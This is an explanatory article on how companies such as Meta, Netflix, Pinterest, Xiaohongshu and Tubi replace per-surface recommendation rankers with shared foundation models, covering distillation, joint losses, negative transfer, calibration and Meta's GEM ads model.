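# Single foundation models for recommendation across many product surfaces

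## Why did each product surface have its own ranking model?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each person from a collection too large to browse. Social networks, video services and online shops all depend on such systems, and a large app uses them in many places, called surfaces, such as a home feed, a page of search results, an ad slot or a notification channel. Instagram's ranked surfaces include Feed, Stories, Reels, the order of comments under a post, the notifications that count as important and the people a user might want to tag, according to a Meta engineering post (2025). Instagram ran more than 1,000 machine-learning models to do this. Shah and Yang (2026), two engineers at Netflix, reported that their company had more than 300, including models for fraud detection and other work besides recommendation.

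Companies usually gave each surface its own ranker, a model that scores candidate items for a user so that the software can put them in order. Since about 2023, Meta, Netflix, LinkedIn and Pinterest have been replacing many of these rankers with shared models.

### One visit, step by step

Instagram's Explore page is a useful example because Meta (2023) described the whole process that narrows billions of posts to one screen. The process described below applies to organic content, meaning items shown without payment. Ads have their own ranking models, whose predictions feed an auction among advertisers.

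Scoring billions of posts with a good model would take far too long, so each visit starts with retrieval, which cuts them to a number that a ranker can handle. Several retrieval methods run side by side, and each contributes hundreds of posts. One might return trending posts, and another might return posts similar to ones the user has liked or saved. A third uses two neural networks, one for users and one for posts, that each produce an embedding (a list of numbers representing the user or post). Training moves a user's embedding close to those of the posts that the user engages with. A post's embedding is the same for every user, so Meta can compute it in advance and search for near neighbors during the visit. Computing the embeddings separately makes retrieval fast, but it prevents the networks from using facts about a particular user and post together, which are usually the most informative.

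Two models then rank the retrieved posts in turn. A light model sorts all of them, which number in the thousands, and a heavier one, which can use facts about the pairing of user and post, scores the top 100. Meta trains the light model to predict which posts the heavy one would rank near the top. This is a form of distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's predictions.

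The heavy ranker does not produce a single verdict on a post. It produces several probabilities: that this user will click, will like, will tap "see less". Something has to turn these into one number, and that is the job of the value formula, which Meta writes roughly as follows:

score = W(click) × P(click) + W(like) × P(like) − W(see less) × P(see less) + …

Each P is a prediction from the ranker, and each W is a weight that the company chooses. In an example with two invented posts, a click has a weight of 1, a watch to the end has a weight of 2, and a hide has a weight of either 10 or 2.

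| | P(click) | P(watch) | P(hide) | Score if a hide weighs 10 | Score if a hide weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Post B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

With the heavy penalty, post A scores 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.20 and ranks below post B, but with the light penalty it ranks above post B. The ranker's predictions are the same in both cases, so improving the ranker would not determine which order is right.

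Most companies keep their weights private, but X is the main exception. When the company was still called Twitter, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that it was the first major social platform to publish its engagement formula. X still describes the final score in its current code as a weighted combination of engagement probabilities. In August 2026 X added its working weights, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like. Mick, an outside reader of the code, compared successive public releases in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* and found that the penalty for "not interested" rose in steps from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in December, compared with 0.708 points for a like. Because these weights multiply probabilities, a rare action can have a very large weight and still add little to a typical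 post's score.

Engineers choose these numbers by experiment rather than from a theory of what users need. At Meta, they pick a goal metric, list other metrics that must not fall by more than a set amount, and run a search procedure that tests settings on live traffic, sometimes for more than a month.

After scoring, a final set of rules rearranges the page. On Explore, these rules remove or demote potentially harmful posts and keep posts by the same author from following one another. Such rules affect whether people come back. When LinkedIn switched off all the diversity rules in its feed as a test, daily active users fell by 0.18%, according to *From Features to Transformers* (2025).

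### Why companies built the surfaces apart

Surfaces had separate models partly because the products differ. A mobile feed is a single list, but a Netflix homepage is a grid, so the system has to rank rows as well as the titles within each row. Feng (2025), in *One model to rule recommendations*, recalled that Netflix had separate models for ranking videos and ranking rows, and for finding shows a member had never watched and shows they had already started. Spotify's *The Rise (and Lessons Learned) of ML Models to Personalize Content* (2021) lists separate models for podcasts, familiar listening and playlists aimed at new listeners, all filling shelves on the same home page.

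People also come to each surface with different intentions. Somebody who types a search has stated a need, while somebody who opens a feed has not. A Pinterest engineer quoted by InfoQ drew the same contrast between a search query and a home feed without context. A search ranker is therefore built around the text of the query, which a feed ranker doesn't have. The surfaces also differ in what counts as a mistake. Bhattacharya, Ostuni and Lamkhede (2024), in *Joint Modeling of Search and Recommendations Via an Unified Contextual Recommender (UniCoRn)*, warned that personalization applied blindly to Netflix search can override the query. A member who mostly watches comedies but types the name of a war film presumably wants the war film.

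Product surfaces also differ in their labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict. On Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app that combines a social feed with shopping, the feed aims to match users' interests, the ads to earn advertisers a return, and the shop to make sales. *OneModel* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes these objectives as correlated but conflicting. Training one model on all of them may cause negative transfer, in which training on one task reduces accuracy on another. For a while, practical experience also supported specialization. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues) reports that different model designs did best on different tasks at Netflix.

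Time limits differ too. Netflix search returns results at every keystroke. *360Brew* (Firooz and Sanjabi, 2025) gives LinkedIn's limit as roughly 400 to 500 milliseconds, with tens of thousands of requests per second. For Meta's ads, *Template-Driven Machine Learning Standardization for Large Model Fleets* (Liu, Landy and colleagues, 2026) rules out a single model for the whole fleet, because the models run under different time limits, on different chips, and under restrictions on where data may reside. These constraints seem the hardest of the reasons to get around, because better training methods may ease a conflict between labels but do not change government rules on where data can go.

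Much of the separation had no such justification. Pinterest had three models for predicting engagement with ads, one each for the home feed, search and related pins. Zhan, Shen and colleagues describe how these started from a similar design but diverged over time in their handling of user histories, their features and their training settings. Liu and colleagues describe the same pattern at Meta, where engineers tuned each model by trial and error until every model had its own development path. Team structure and habit probably explain the separate models as much as user intent does.

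Even with separate rankers, behavior on one surface could influence recommendations on another if engineers had built a feature for it. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists, among the signals behind its predictions, which Instagram surfaces a user visited before the current post.

### What the separation cost

The most visible drawback of separate models was repeated work. According to Feng, one model at Netflix counted a member's past actions, another counted them within several time windows, and another measured how similar past titles were to a candidate. All used the same viewing history, but each had its own code to maintain. Bhattacharya and colleagues call the result technical debt, the engineers' term for maintenance that builds up when a quick solution stays in place.

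Improvements also failed to spread from one model to another. A company that has to tune k promising techniques separately for each of n models faces n × k rounds of tuning, or 4,000 rounds for 200 models and 20 techniques. Techniques also interfere with one another, so in the worst case engineers would have to consider 2^k combinations for each model. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues at Meta, engineers working the old way completed an average of two model updates each in a half-year development cycle. At LinkedIn, too, each new architecture reached the rankers one at a time.

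Evidence from Meta's ads suggests that tuning each model by hand often did not make it more accurate. Models rebuilt from a few standard designs, though still trained separately, predicted 0.77% better on average than the hand-tuned models they replaced. That average excludes the 4.4% of models that performed poorly on the standard design and never launched, but counting their gain as zero lowers it only to 0.74%. Hand-tuning seems to have helped less than its practitioners believed, at least when each team had limited time and noisy tests.

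Small and new surfaces lacked data. In the Xiaohongshu sample, ads had about 20 units of traffic and the shop about 15 for every 100 in organic recommendation. A ranker trained only on shop data uses a small part of what the company knows about the same people, and Zhang and colleagues point out that what users read often reveals what they intend to buy. A new surface has no history. Firooz and Sanjabi explained that launching one at LinkedIn meant collecting data, building a ranker and deploying it before the surface could work properly.

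Large fleets of models are also hard to monitor. Instagram's product teams kept their own records of which models were live, if they kept any. Meta had no consistent definition of prediction quality across models, and declines in ranking quality went unnoticed.

### A/B tests, engagement metrics and proxies

Whether a merged ranker is better than the separate ones depends on how a company measures "better". Engineers usually start with offline tests, which check a model's predictions against recorded behavior. These tests take little effort but can mislead. Steck and colleagues found that large offline gains at Netflix did not always show up once members used the system. Companies therefore normally decide with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new system and keeps the others on the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than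 chance would produce is an effect of the new system.

The company mostly compares engagement metrics, which count clicks, likes, minutes spent and days on which people open the app. The effects are often small. When Xiaohongshu tested its shared ranker, time spent in the Explore feed rose by 0.33%, while the click rate on ads in the feed rose by 8.18%. But Meta's engineers wrote that even a 1% gain in time spent on Instagram might justify doubling computing costs, though a 0.05% gain probably would not.

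An A/B test gives good evidence about cause, but only for the quantity measured and the period of the test. Time spent is a proxy for how well the app served the user, which nobody can observe directly. It is an imperfect proxy because people also spend time on things they dislike.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of the gap. The study surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard scale of 19 values. It then compared the posts in each user's "Following" feed, which comes from accounts the user chose, with those in the "For You" feed, which the ranker fills. The ranker was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they were at odds with the user's stated values than if they were in line with them. The paper's explanation is that people engage more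 with content they disagree with, mainly by replying, and the formula counts a reply as interest.

The finding concerns one platform, and survey answers are a proxy too, since a person may value hearing from opponents without saying so on a questionnaire. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own article on the study, suggests that feeds drift away from users' values as the algorithm gets better at reading behavior. The comparison of two feeds it describes does not test that, but the possibility is serious and especially relevant to merged models, because their main promise is to read behavior better.

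Merging rankers changes the part of the system that makes predictions. What the system optimizes also depends on the weights in each value formula and on the metric that decides which version launches, and these can stay the same. A company could train one model for every surface and still let the search and feed teams set their own weights. Conversely, a thousand separate rankers can all serve one target if every launch has to be justified by the time it adds across the whole app, as in the example from Meta's engineers. Whether merging the models also merges their objectives therefore has to be established for each company.

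## How can one model serve several surfaces?

Companies share models across surfaces in five main ways, which the table orders roughly by how much is shared. They range from separate rankers that all read a common description of the user to a single network that ranks everything, with a few symbols in its input to identify the surface. The order is rough because distillation shares predictions rather than parts of a network. The last column lists the serving models, which score items live when a user opens a surface.

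| Design | Common to all surfaces | Separate for each surface | Runs live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared user embedding | The model that produces the embedding | The whole ranker | The rankers, and sometimes the embedding model |
| 2. Pretrained network inside each ranker | The network's starting parameters | The fine-tuned copy and the rest of the ranker | Each ranker with its copy inside |
| 3. Distillation | A large teacher model | A small student model | The students only |
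| 4. One network with several outputs | The main body of the network | The output layers and often some inputs | The shared network, or one saved version per surface |
| 5. One model with the surface in its input | The whole network | The input | One network |

### Turning several logs into one history

Sharing usually begins with the data. A shared model reads a user history sequence, a time-ordered list of what the person did on every surface. An invented example might look like this:

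| Time | Surface | Item | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Feed | Video about trail running | Watched to the end |
| 9:04 | Search | "trail shoes" | Typed the query |
| 9:05 | Ad slot | Ad for road shoes | Hid it |
| 9:30 | Shop | Trail shoes | Bought them |

Logs from different surfaces contain different fields, such as a price for a purchase or words for a search. At Xiaohongshu, Zhang and colleagues gave organic recommendation, ads and the shop each its own small layer to convert its item features into an embedding of a standard size. They then added embeddings for the surface, the action, the time since the previous action and the position in the list. This puts every event in the same format while preserving which surface it came from.

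PayPal breaks events down further. *SAGA* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines checkout payments, transfers between people, app activity, emails and push notifications. A lookup table translates each event into six fields, such as surface, product and depth of interaction. Each field becomes a token, the unit that a language model reads, and a separator token brings the total to seven per event. This lets the model weigh one detail of an old event without the rest. By Pang and colleagues' count, Meta's sequence architecture HSTU uses two tokens per event, and Pinterest's PinFM uses one.

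Using more tokens to describe each event leaves room for fewer events. An input of 1,024 tokens holds 1,024 events at one token each, but only 146 at seven tokens each. PayPal left out the identity of individual items, which kept its vocabulary to 378 tokens. Its sequences can record that somebody clicked on a type of product in an email, but not which item.

A long shared history may still come mostly from one surface. Xiaohongshu's deployed model takes 500 events as input. If those events are split across surfaces in the same proportions as the platform's traffic, about 370 come from organic recommendation, 74 from ads and 56 from the shop. Doubling the length to 1,000 events raised AUC by only 0.0005. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a clicked item, above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

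Events merged from different surfaces also have to be correctly ordered. When Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined histories from several Meta platforms into one stream for *Mosaic*, inconsistent timestamps sometimes put actions in the wrong order. Their sequence model assumes chronological order, so they had to enforce it before training.

### Sharing an embedding

In the first design, a large "upstream" model is trained on the combined data and produces an embedding of each user, which separate rankers use as an additional input. A ranker can benefit from a much larger upstream model without growing itself. During training, Meta's Mosaic models have two parts. A user tower takes only information about the user as input, while a second network takes other information and learns to predict engagement. Prediction errors are used to adjust both parts, so the tower learns to compress the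 user information that helps the predictions. Meta then deploys only the tower.

Meta computes some of these embeddings live and others in bulk beforehand. Pinterest's ads system regularly refreshes its embeddings instead of computing them in real time, according to *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025). Refreshing in advance reduces the computation needed during a visit, but an embedding computed last night doesn't reflect a search made this morning.

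Another weakness, familiar from retrieval, is that a user tower cannot use facts about the pairing of user and item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LFM4Ads*, describe a partial remedy at Tencent. Their upstream model also produces a list of numbers for each user-item pair that it processes. Storing these lists for every possible pair is impractical, so Tencent keeps a running average for each user:

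new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest pair

The value of β falls as the time since the last update grows. For an active user it might be 0.9, so the latest pair contributes 10% of the new average. For a user returning after a month it might be 0.2, so the latest pair contributes 80%. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on KuaiRand-1K, a public dataset of behavior in 15 parts of an app. Compared with an ordinary user embedding, the average raised AUC by 0.0015 in the largest part and 0.0041 in a medium-sized one. The test covered only 1,000 users, but Tencent has also used the system on its ad platform since late 2024.

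Surfaces can share embeddings without sharing a single upstream model. In a prototype comparison with equal data and computing power, Zheng and colleagues found that several small specialist models produced better embeddings than one large generalist. Meta's specialists are divided by type of data. For example, one family handles action sequences and another handles counts of past activity. All of them can use data from several surfaces, so the result is evidence against one giant user model but not against cross-surface learning.

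A general embedding may also work poorly for a particular surface. To address this, Meta trains some towers alongside a copy of the ranker that will use them, which brings back some of the surface-specific tuning that the design was meant to remove.

### Sharing a pretrained network

The second design gives each ranker the network itself instead of its output. Engineers train a network on data from many surfaces, copy its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) into each ranker, and fine-tune each ranker by continuing to train it on data from its own surface. At Tencent, the copied parts include the layers that combine user and item, so a ranker can evaluate the actual candidate instead of relying on an average of past pairs.

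Jiang and colleagues recommend this approach for new rankers, which start with knowledge from every surface and therefore need less training. However, the ranker must have much the same architecture as the upstream model, so adding an embedding is easier for a mature ranker with years of custom engineering. Pinterest's PinFM follows the second design, and Netflix uses both that design and shared embeddings, according to ZenML's *Integrating Foundation Models into Production Personalization Systems* (2025).

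When engineers fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each surface, the surfaces share only the starting weights. A later improvement to the original model reaches a surface only when engineers repeat the transfer. Each ranker also has to run its copy live, which takes more compute than looking up an embedding.

### Sharing a teacher

Distillation allows the shared model to be far too slow for live use. A large teacher predicts what users will do, and smaller students learn from both those predictions and the real outcomes. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rec-Distill*, describe teachers at ByteDance with up to 24 billion parameters outside the embedding tables and histories of up to 20,000 events. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

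student loss = α × (error against the real outcome) + (1 − α) × (difference from the teacher)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. For a click, the second term is normally the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probability p is from the teacher's probability q:

difference = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

For example, if the user did not click, the teacher predicted 8% and α is 0.5, the student's loss is lowest when it predicts 4%. Training on the real outcome alone would have pushed the student's prediction toward zero. The teacher's 8% adds information because it distinguishes an item the user might have clicked from one the user would almost never click.

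ByteDance modified this recipe to give live predictions some protection if the teacher malfunctions. Each student has a main output, which learns only from real outcomes and serves users, and an auxiliary output, which also learns from the teacher. The two share most of the network, so the teacher's knowledge still reaches the main output indirectly.

The teacher must keep learning as new data arrive, because its accuracy otherwise drops quickly. ByteDance saves the teacher's prediction for each example as the teacher processes it, and students later train on the saved predictions. Predictions collected afterwards would be misleading, since recommendation models tend to memorize examples they have trained on. One set of saved predictions can train many students, so they share the compute used for the teacher. *External Large Foundation Model* (2025) gives the same economic reason for using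 one teacher across Meta's ad models. Meta (2026) describes its GEM model as the center of its ads system, and Meta (2025) lists distillation among the ways GEM passes knowledge to hundreds of serving models.

Students do not inherit everything. Ding and colleagues measure the share of the teacher's advantage that survives:

share kept = (distilled student − ordinary student) / (teacher − ordinary student)

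If a teacher is 1% more accurate than an ordinary student and distillation improves the student by 0.6%, the student keeps 60% of the teacher's advantage. ByteDance's best setting kept slightly more than that, so more than a third of a larger model's benefit may never reach users. One reason is that the student learns from a single predicted number per example, which carries little information. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) notes that some companies therefore also send students the teacher's embeddings, which combines distillation with the first design.

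Distillation compresses a model. It transfers knowledge from one surface to another only if the teacher was trained on data from both.

### Sharing one network with several outputs

In the fourth design, surfaces share most of a network during training but have their own final layers. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple model of this kind on KuaiRand-1K. It produced 15 scores for each user-item pair, one for each part of the app, and training on each example used only the score for the part it came from.

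Pinterest's model for predicting engagement with ads has larger surface-specific sections. Zhan and colleagues describe a shared body followed by separate modules for the home feed and search, each of which handles only its own surface's traffic. Pinterest trains this as one model, then saves a separate version for each surface, so it has two models in service.

Besides using separate outputs, Xiaohongshu's network also specializes with a gate that multiplies each internal signal by a number between 0 and 1, depending on the surface. The average gate value was 0.61 for organic recommendation, 0.54 for ads and 0.58 for the shop. These averages show that the network processes the surfaces differently, but not that the difference helps. Removing the gate lowered AUC for ad clicks by 0.0011, which is better evidence that it helps.

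Merging models doesn't automatically save computing power. Pinterest's early merged versions were slower because they contained features and modules from both surfaces. Xiaohongshu cut response time from 270 to 90 milliseconds while enlarging the network from 173 million to 230 million parameters, excluding the embedding tables. Zhang and colleagues attribute the speed mainly to engineering changes, such as computing the user's representation once and reusing it for every candidate. Separate models could have used some of the same methods.

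### The joint loss and the largest surface

A network that several surfaces share needs one loss that covers them all. In its simplest form, this is a weighted sum:

joint loss = w₁ × L₁ + w₂ × L₂ + … + wₙ × Lₙ

Here L₁ is the average prediction error on the first surface and w₁ is the weight on that error. If engineers pool the data and average the error over all examples, each surface's weight equals its share of the data.

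Suppose a feed supplies 90% of the examples and a shop 10%, and they share a parameter that controls how much a recent action raises the scores of similar items. The best value for the feed is 1, because people who watch one hiking video often watch another. In the shop it is −0.5, because somebody who has just bought a tent rarely wants a second one. If each surface's loss is the squared distance from its best value, training gives these results:

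| Training | Parameter | Feed loss | Shop loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data (weights 0.9 and 0.1) | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.82 |
| Equal weights (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| A separate parameter for each surface | 1 and −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The feed has nine times as many examples as the shop, so training on pooled data puts the parameter close to the value that best fits the feed, and the shop's predictions are poor. Engineers can equalize the weights by counting every shop example nine times or by drawing equal numbers of examples from both surfaces, but both methods give the quirks of the shop's small sample more influence. A company may also have good reasons to give its largest surface more weight.

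At Xiaohongshu, Zhang and colleagues sample the training data so that organic recommendation does not dominate. They also weight each business in inverse proportion to its AUC, which favors businesses that are harder to predict. This weighting looks very weak. The click AUCs were 0.7905 for organic recommendation and 0.7712 for ads, so if the weights followed those figures, ads would get only 2.5% more weight than organic recommendation. Most of the rebalancing probably comes from the sampling.

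The full loss also includes an error for predicting the next item in the combined history. This term counts most early in training, when the network is learning general patterns, and less later, as the surface-specific predictions come to dominate the loss.

The weights in a joint loss determine which surface's prediction errors matter most in training. They are separate from the weights in a value formula, so a team can change the loss weights without changing the formula.

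### Putting the surface in the input

Surfaces can share even a network's final layers if the input identifies the surface. *One Model to Serve Them All* (Jia, Qi and colleagues) describes a fairly simple version at Instacart, the grocery delivery company. Instacart had separate models to predict ad clicks on its browsing pages, such as "Buy It Again" and product collection pages. It replaced them with one network that receives the page type as a feature. The network also multiplies pairs of features together, so a feature's effect can depend on the page. Some information, such as a collection's name, exists on only one surface. On the other surfaces, the engineers fill in a default value, which the network learns to treat as missing information.

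Tubi, a video streaming service, applied the idea to a language model. In *TubiFM*, Salle, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with Llama 3.2 1B, an open Meta model with about a billion parameters, and trained it further on what they call user stories. A story lists a viewer's sessions in order, including unsuccessful searches, and records the surface and the row on the page where each watch began. Each of the roughly 100,000 titles has its own token.

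To rank titles, Tubi's software adds the start of a new watch event to the end of the story, and the model assigns a probability to each title as the next token. For search, the software first adds the viewer's query. To rank the rows of a page, it adds the name of the surface and reads the probabilities of the row tokens instead. All three tasks use the same parameters, and a single pass through the network scores every title. LinkedIn's 360Brew went further by expressing the history and the task in ordinary language.

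With these inputs, engineers have no surface weights to set, but frequent kinds of events still have more influence because a language model's loss counts every token it has to predict. Tubi's sample contains about 800 million watches and 66 million searches, or 12 watches per search.

One set of parameters can evidently handle search, ranking rows and ranking titles. After A/B tests, Tubi adopted the model for search and ranking rows. Salle and colleagues report its use for ranking titles only as an experiment, in which viewing time did not differ significantly from the old system's.

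### How negative transfer arises

The tent example shows how negative transfer works, in which training on one task hurts another. Each training step computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move every parameter to reduce the error. If the feed's examples push a shared parameter up and the shop's push it down, the update is a compromise. Giving one surface's examples more weight moves the harm to the other surface. Jiang and colleagues cite this "seesaw effect" and limits on response time as reasons for not serving every surface from one joint model.

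The usual remedy is to let the network behave differently where the surfaces differ, through separate outputs, a gate, or a feature that identifies the surface. In the tent example, a network given the surface as an input could learn both values. The danger is greater when the network lacks the capacity to represent both patterns, or when its input omits whatever distinguishes them.

Conflict can also arise when new output layers start training. Their parameters are nearly random, so their first gradients are mostly noise. Xiaohongshu prevents these gradients from changing the shared network during a warm-up period. Without the warm-up, AUC for ad clicks was 0.7696 instead of 0.7712.

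Detecting negative transfer requires a comparison with separately trained models of the same design. If a company tests its merged model only against older and simpler rankers, gains from a better architecture can hide any losses from sharing. Zhang and colleagues made the same-design comparison and found that joint training left click accuracy for organic recommendation practically unchanged.

### Why each surface needs its own calibration

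A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the events happen. When it predicts a 2% click rate for a group of ads, people should click on them about 2% of the time. This has to hold on each surface, and an accurate average across all surfaces does not guarantee it.

Suppose people click 1% of the ads they see in a feed and 11% of those they see in search, and the feed accounts for 90% of views. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. A model that predicts 2% everywhere is right on average, but its prediction is twice the true rate in the feed and less than a fifth of it in search. A model that takes the surface as an input would avoid an error this large, but a single correction fitted to all the traffic can still leave smaller errors of the same kind.

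Pinterest first used one calibration layer, a final step that adjusts the network's raw scores, for both the home feed and search. Zhan and colleagues found that this mixed two different patterns of traffic, and separate layers performed better in online experiments. A common form of such a layer is:

calibrated probability = σ(a × raw score + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and each surface gets its own a and b.

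Doubling every click prediction in the feed would not change the order of items sorted by click probability alone, but it can change the order once the system combines that probability with something else. In a value formula, doubling the predicted click rate has the same effect as accidentally doubling the weight on clicks. In advertising, the expected value of showing an ad is the advertiser's bid per click times the probability of a click. At a bid of $1, a prediction of 2% makes a view worth 2 cents, and 4% makes it worth 4 cents. An ad with an inflated prediction could then wrongly clear a minimum price or displace an organic post.

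Jia and colleagues report that Instacart's merged model improved calibration by roughly 64% to 77% on every surface except "Buy It Again". They say this improvement led to fairer auction prices. The models it replaced used decision trees, an older technique, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from merging and how much from using a better type of model.

### Merging surfaces is different from merging stages

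Many papers call a recommender "unified" because it merges two stages, retrieval and ranking. Merging stages is separate from merging surfaces. A company can merge the stages of its feed recommender without training it on data from the shop, or share a ranker between the feed and the shop while each keeps its own retrieval.

| | Separate stages | Merged stages |
|---|---|---|
| **One surface** | The traditional ranker | *OneRanker* at Tencent |
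| **Several surfaces** | Xiaohongshu's shared ranker | Tubi's model |

*OneRanker* (2026) replaced retrieval and the first round of ranking for ads in Weixin Channels, a video service. It selects 500 ads from the full catalog, orders them, and passes them to the existing final ranker. In Tubi's test on titles, one model replaced more than a dozen retrieval methods and the ranker that followed them.

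Two Pinterest systems show the difference between merging surfaces and merging stages. *PinRec* (Botta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) merges surfaces at the retrieval stage, to address the need for a separate model on each surface in generative retrieval, where a model produces candidates from the user's history. *UniPinRec* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) builds on *PinRec* by merging stages. Its joint loss adds the error in predicting the next item, which trains retrieval, to the error in predicting actions such as saves and hides, which trains ranking. The loss therefore sums over stages, though it looks much like a sum over surfaces.

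Merging retrieval and ranking saves repeated work because both stages process the same user history. In UniPinRec, retrieval stores its intermediate results, and ranking reuses them. For a history of 1,000 events, comparing every event with every other takes on the order of a million operations, while comparing 100 candidates with the stored history takes about 100,000. Pinterest initially deployed the model for retrieval and light ranking, leaving its final ranker in place.

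The word "unified" is hardest to interpret when a system runs on several surfaces. *UNIQUE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that merges retrieval and ranking and serves Baidu's home feed, discovery page and short videos, with a set of prediction targets that varies by surface. The same design could be trained as three separate copies, and behavior on one surface would change predictions on another only if they shared parameters or training data.

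## How far has Meta merged its ranking models?

Meta has merged its ranking models furthest in ads. It has been using an architecture called Lattice to replace groups of specialized ad rankers with fewer, broader ones. It has also built GEM, the large model at the center of its ads system. The 2026 version of GEM covers every ad surface, but it works mainly by passing knowledge to the smaller models that rank ads live. A model that ranks ads and organic content together still appears to be a research project.

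### Fewer ad rankers under Lattice

Lattice lets one model rank ads across several surfaces and types of advertiser goals. By its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Meta had removed about 100 ad models and planned to remove 200 more. Late in 2025, it merged the model for ads in Facebook Stories into its overall Facebook model.

It is hard to tell how much the consolidation helped. The Acquirer's Multiple's *Meta Platforms Q3 2025* (2025), an investment blog's summary of the October call, credits it with nearly 3% more conversions, which are actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases or app installations. The summary leaves out which ads improved and what Meta compared them with. Some of the gain may have come from better model designs rather than sharing, as happened when Meta's engineers standardized ad models that still trained separately.

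The number of models removed is also a poor measure of how much traffic has moved, since a hundred models for minor ad formats might handle fewer ads than one model for Facebook's main feed. In November 2025, after removing the first hundred, Meta said it still had hundreds of models serving ads to users. Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, also wrote of "hundreds" eleven months later. Meta's engineers have ruled out using a single model for the whole fleet.

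### GEM's first design

GEM, short for Generative Ads Recommendation Model, leaves the serving models in place and gives them a common source of knowledge. Meta launched it in 2025 and trained it on people's behavior toward both ads and organic posts, so a video someone watched for fun could affect which ads they saw.

The model handles two kinds of input. One is the user history sequence, and the other consists of facts with no order in time, such as a person's age and location or an ad's format. For the unordered facts, GEM builds on a method called a factorization machine, which gives each feature an embedding and measures how two features interact by multiplying their embeddings number by number and adding up the results:

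interaction(i, j) = vᵢ₁ × vⱼ₁ + vᵢ₂ × vⱼ₂ + … + vᵢₖ × vⱼₖ

This way, a model with a thousand features needs to learn only a thousand embeddings to estimate an interaction for each of the 499,500 pairs. GEM stacks layers of this kind to find more complex combinations as well.

Earlier ad models usually compressed a person's history into a short list of numbers before combining it with anything else, which can discard useful details. For example, a camera search from three months ago is irrelevant to most ads but highly relevant to an ad for a camera bag, and a summary computed without reference to the ad may omit that search. GEM keeps the full sequence available throughout, alternating between layers that process the history and layers that combine it with other features.

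Meta transferred GEM's knowledge directly to major serving models that used the same kind of data. For others, it first transferred the knowledge to an intermediate foundation model for one domain, and then from that model to the domain's serving models. Each transfer can lose some of the teacher model's advantage. If two successive transfers each kept 60% of it, roughly the share that ByteDance's best student models kept, only 36% would reach the serving model. Meta's losses may be smaller because it also shared embeddings and parts of the network.

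GEM's predictions could also be out of date by the time a serving model learned from them, or could concern a slightly different outcome from the one that mattered on a given surface. Meta added a small component, the Student Adapter, that corrects the predictions using recent results. For example, if GEM predicts a 2% click rate for a group of ads but the recent rate is 3%, the adapter learns to raise the prediction before the serving model trains on it. Meta reported that these methods together made the transfer twice as effective as standard distillation.

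Much of GEM's progress came from training it on more hardware. Meta reported that it increased effective training compute 23-fold by using 16 times as many GPUs (the chips used to train such models) and running them 1.43 times as efficiently.

### One central model for every ad surface

Li, Liu and colleagues announced in *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (October 2026) that a single central model had replaced separate optimization for domains such as Facebook, Instagram and Reels. The new GEM predicts clicks on all of Meta's ad surfaces and conversions for the main advertiser goals, from purchases on an advertiser's website to app installations.

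The announcement casts some doubt on how central the first GEM was. In 2025 Meta had already described it as learning across surfaces, citing Instagram video ads that improved predictions in Facebook's feed. Both accounts could be accurate if the first GEM learned from behavior on many surfaces but Meta still tuned it separately for each domain. The 2025 description also listed coverage of all major surfaces as future work.

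Pooling data is particularly useful for ads because conversions are rare. Suppose a surface shows a million ads, people click on 1% of them, and 2% of those clicks lead to a purchase. That leaves 200 purchases to learn from. A surface with a fiftieth of the traffic would have four. A model trained on every surface can use data from the large ones to learn what usually precedes a purchase, and then only needs to learn how the small one differs.

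Meta says GEM has trillions of parameters in its embedding tables and billions in the rest of the network. The larger number is not comparable with the size of a language model, because each prediction looks up only the table entries for the person, ad and events involved. The parameters outside the tables do most of the calculation.

### Kunlun and the cost of long histories

The architecture behind the 2026 model is called Kunlun. Its purpose is to make GEM improve predictably as it grows, which language models do and recommendation models often have not. Researchers describe such improvement with a scaling law, commonly written as:

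error = floor + a / Cᵇ

C is the training compute, and the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes. If b were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the error above the floor by about 21%. Li and colleagues explain that recommendation models built on transformers, the architecture behind language models, have not followed such a curve well because their inputs are so varied and people's behavior keeps changing.

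Meta designed Kunlun alongside the latest GPUs to make larger and deeper networks affordable and able to process longer histories. At 2.5 times the complexity of earlier versions, GEM still improved along a scaling curve like those of language models. Li and colleagues do not give a value for b with this result, so the result indicates that extra compute kept helping but not how much accuracy Meta gains for the money it spends.

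Long histories take a lot of compute because a standard transformer compares every token with every other token. GEM's histories range from hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens, and a history of 10,240 tokens requires about 105 million comparisons. Meta first compared each token only with its neighbors, which cut the delay in the part of the network that makes these comparisons by up to 68% with no loss in prediction quality. It then divided the history into blocks of 64 tokens and compared tokens only within their own block. A 10,240-token history makes 160 blocks, which reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 160, to about 655,000.

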